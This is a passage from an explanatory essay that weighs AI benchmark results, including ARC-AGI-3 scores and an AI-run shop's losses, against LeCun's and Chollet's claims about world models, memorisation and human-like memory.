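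12 hours × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 3.9 hours

The actual figure is less than a third of that. On 70-minute tasks, this imaginary model would fail about 6% of the time, while the real one fails about 20% of the time. So the real model's failures don't simply accumulate with task length. It fails some tasks that take a person about an hour and completes others that take more than a working day.

A customer who needs reliable work will notice this unevenness more than you would expect from an average score. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests uncritically, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop isn't an experiment, and a human manager might also have lost money, but paying the rent is far easier than the mathematics that models can do.

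The same pattern appears in research work. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the questions, and the news site Help Net Security reported that they also intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. We don't know how many of those tasks would have failed without help, but counting any that would have failed as successes overstates what the agents can do alone.

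### Learning more from less

Most models don't change after their developers release them. A person who works somewhere for a year learns which colleague to ask and which machine sticks, and much of this knowledge never gets written down. Unless someone retrains it, a model can use such knowledge only while the knowledge remains in its input. Astra developed its own shorthand for each ARC game to record where objects were and what each control did. According to Huxiu, it discards this shorthand afterwards, so it can't build on it in the next task.

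Models also need far more text than people do to learn a language. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about as many as a person encounters in childhood. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text. Many entrants in the first year arranged their texts from easy to hard, as a school might. The organisers found that this mostly didn't help, so copying one feature of human education isn't enough to make a model learn from as little text as a person does.

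But a system that needed an enormous amount of text to become competent can then learn some new skills from less experience than a person. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra with OpenAI's memory features used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize set that standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Leaving out the people who gave up makes the standard harder to beat.

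Whether we call this efficient depends on what we count. The number of moves leaves out what a model learned in training and the reasoning it does between moves. Astra's best-scoring run of the test cost $18,817. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity in attempting one game. But people also come to the test with years of experience, often with other games, and a brain that evolution shaped. The number of moves is the right measure of how quickly a system adapts to something new. Models are still far behind people in how much experience it takes to produce a general learner from scratch.

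### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, thinks that capable machines need a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next and what the machine's possible actions would lead to. A machine could plan by trying out actions in its model before taking them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that machines learn such models largely by watching the world, as he believes babies do. The models would predict the important features of a scene instead of every detail. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

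One of LeCun's predictions has failed. On a podcast in early 2022, he said that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains this. Later models answer such questions easily. On Studdiford and Lupyan's broader set of questions about everyday causes, DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the human average, although it had learned from text alone. Text evidently contains much more about the physical world than LeCun thought.

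He also argued that mistakes must accumulate in any system that writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

For an error rate of 0.1% and 5,000 tokens, P is 0.7%. The formula holds if no mistake can be undone, but reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero often correct their mistakes. They now solve problems that take many thousands of tokens of reasoning.

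LeCun's main claim has done better than these predictions. When Astra played the ARC games, it wrote down the positions of objects and rules for how they interacted, and used them to plan sequences of moves. In a version of the test where it could also run code, it wrote programs for a maze with guards and patrols, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. This is a world model in LeCun's sense, since it predicts the results of actions and Astra plans with it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it vindicates his campaign for symbolic world models.

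The record supports the claim that a system needs some way to predict the results of its actions, at least in games like these, but it counts against the claim that a language model can't have one. These games use a grid that waits for the player's next move, whereas a kitchen keeps changing while you think, and milk left on the stove can boil over. LeCun could still be right that models that learn by watching will do better with physical objects and continuous motion.

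### Chollet and the limits of memorisation

Chollet objected that language models can't adapt to a task unlike anything in their training text, because they mostly retrieve and combine patterns from that text. He once said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing researchers into work on language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

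For several years the evidence supported Chollet. ARC-AGI-1, his first set of puzzles, required the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024, while language models became vastly larger. Models that answer without a chain of thought still do badly on it, and scores rose only with reasoning models. So Chollet was right that scaling up pretraining alone would not be enough. But the systems that did well were language models with additional training, so language models were not the dead end he had described.

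The expectation about efficiency failed most clearly. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize thought that even a model that solved a game would need many more moves than a person. It now says this is true only of brute-force methods. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Chollet had at least said in advance what would change his assessment. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he told *Fast Company* at the launch that rapid gains on the benchmark would represent real progress towards AGI. Those gains came within six months.

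The foundation's paper also claims that reasoning models work well only where they already have enough knowledge of the subject and where a program can check their answers exactly during training. The scores haven't refuted this claim. FrontierMath fits this description, and so do games, where winning is unambiguous, but running a shop doesn't. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best on tasks whose answers a program can check and to have many problems with open-ended ones.

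The paper claims that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a subject. This overstates human ability, since content effects, such as those on Wason's card problem, show that human reasoning also depends on the subject. People may depend on familiar subjects less than models do, but the experiments don't support a sharp division.

### What a counterexample can show

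A human feature isn't necessary for an ability if even one system has the ability without the feature. Language models provide several such cases. A model can do research-level mathematics after learning from a hundred thousand times as many words as any child hears. It can learn an unfamiliar game without permanent changes to its weights, and it can answer questions about stoves without ever having had a body. These cases are evidence that those particular abilities don't require childlike learning, a changing brain or a body.

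The same method can't yet show that human-like *reasoning* is unnecessary, because that would require knowing how the system reasons. Outsiders know little about how Astra works, as Marcus complains. It may do mathematics by following steps that mathematicians invented and wrote down, and if so, its success wouldn't be evidence that human methods are unnecessary. Systems whose methods we can inspect provide better evidence. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after learning from its own games, and Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers without carrying. But playing Go and adding numbers are narrow skills. Nobody has yet shown that a generally capable system reasons in a thoroughly inhuman way.

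On the other side, people are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and we can't tell from one example which of its features matter. People who reason well also sleep and forget names. Some of the features that LeCun and Chollet emphasise are better candidates, because they can explain why a general system would need them. A system that couldn't predict the results of its actions would have to try everything, and one that couldn't learn would fail at whatever its designers hadn't foreseen. These are arguments that a general system must be able to predict and learn, but it may not need to do either the way people do.

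### Memory without a human brain

Memory is the best example of a function that a system can have without providing it the way humans do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that the new games would require memory, and Astra's two scores show that they did. But Astra didn't need a human kind of memory. In people, lasting memories depend on changes in the connections between nerve cells. Astra used a record of its earlier reasoning and summaries of older material, while its weights stayed the same throughout.

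Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes *capability contortions*. In their view, developers use very long inputs to make up for a model's inability to store memories, and search engines to make up for its unreliable recall. They argue that these substitutes are inefficient, fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience, and create a false impression of general ability.

The ARC results count against part of this. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the runs with OpenAI's memory features used 49% fewer tokens, so managing memory outside the weights made the model more efficient as well as more successful. It is hard to dismiss a substitute that works this well as an illusion. But people can finish most of the games in a few minutes, and the designers aimed for no more than about 20 minutes, so these results don't test the claim about weeks. Huxiu says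 that Astra can work on its own for several days. That would be a more relevant test, but success on one long project still wouldn't show that a model gets better at its job from one project to the next.

A summary also loses whatever its writer didn't think was important. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, because thousands of earlier patients have changed how she sees this one. It's hard to see how a page of notes could replace that. A developer could instead let experience change the model's weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that does this continually. This would be closer to how humans remember, but a developer would choose it because it worked better.

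The AI that ran the shop in San Francisco didn't necessarily need a human-like memory to pay its rent on time, because a calendar would have reminded it. But it would need to retain many small observations for months, and recognise when one mattered, to learn which suppliers deliver late in winter or which employee never asks for leave without a good reason. People do this with brains that keep changing. A large enough archive with good search might do as well, but we can't tell from the games because they are too short.
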